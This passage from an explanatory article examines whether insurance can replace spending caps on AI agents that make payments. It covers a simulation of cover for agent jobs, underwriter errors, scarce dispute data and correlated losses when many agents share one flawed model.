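Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an assumed average failure rate of 15%, which wasn't taken from real agents. With no margin, customers chose cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended in debt. With a 100% margin, customers chose cover for 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

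Those reductions overstate the benefit because the loss figures exclude premiums. A customer who pays $20 a job for cover that returns $20 a job on average has steadier costs but saves nothing on average. Some of the reduction also comes from risky jobs that did not go ahead because the company refused to post collateral.

The underwriter's mistakes had a much larger effect. When it failed to detect any of the risk, it charged almost nothing, 82% of jobs had cover, and it finished 67,483 in debt. Customers in the simulation still received their payouts, but real customers might not if their underwriter ran out of money.

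### Can cover replace a cap?

Hua and colleagues think estimating risk is harder than moving the money. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), co-author Chandler Fang calls their paper a first step and says models for different uses will have to follow. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds the same gap in earlier proposals for insuring agents, which leave the estimate of losses outside the contract.

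Insurers have little data on agent purchases. Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) reports that American Express hasn't seen an increase in disputes linked to them. This is mildly reassuring, but there may be too few such purchases to reveal a problem. By the earlier formula, 80 payments without an error are consistent with an error rate from zero to 3.7%, so the fair premium on a $1,000 payment could be anything up to $37. A cautious insurer will charge near the top of that range or refuse to cover the payment.

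More data wouldn't solve the problem of shared flaws. If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with an exposure of $1,750 and a 2% chance of losing it in a year, its expected claims are $350,000 a year. But if all the customers use the same model and one flaw affects every agent, claims could reach $17.5 million at once, or 50 years of expected claims. The insurer would need a lot of spare capital, or would have to limit what it paid on each policy.

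Insurers are also likely to demand limits before they sell cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a technical standard that insurers could use to decide which controls to check, and notes that a lapsed certificate could be grounds for refusing a claim. An insurer might therefore refuse to pay an owner who removed the agent's cap after buying cover.

The case for replacing a cap is strongest when an agent needs to handle more money than its owner can afford to lose. If the owner can bear a $1,000 loss and a well-funded insurer has agreed to cover the rest of any loss up to $10,000, a $10,000 cap could be reasonable. The policy would have to cover mistakes, manipulation and stolen keys, and the owner would have to be able to wait for the claim to be paid. If the policy has exclusions like MetaMask's, the owner should keep the cap at $1,000.
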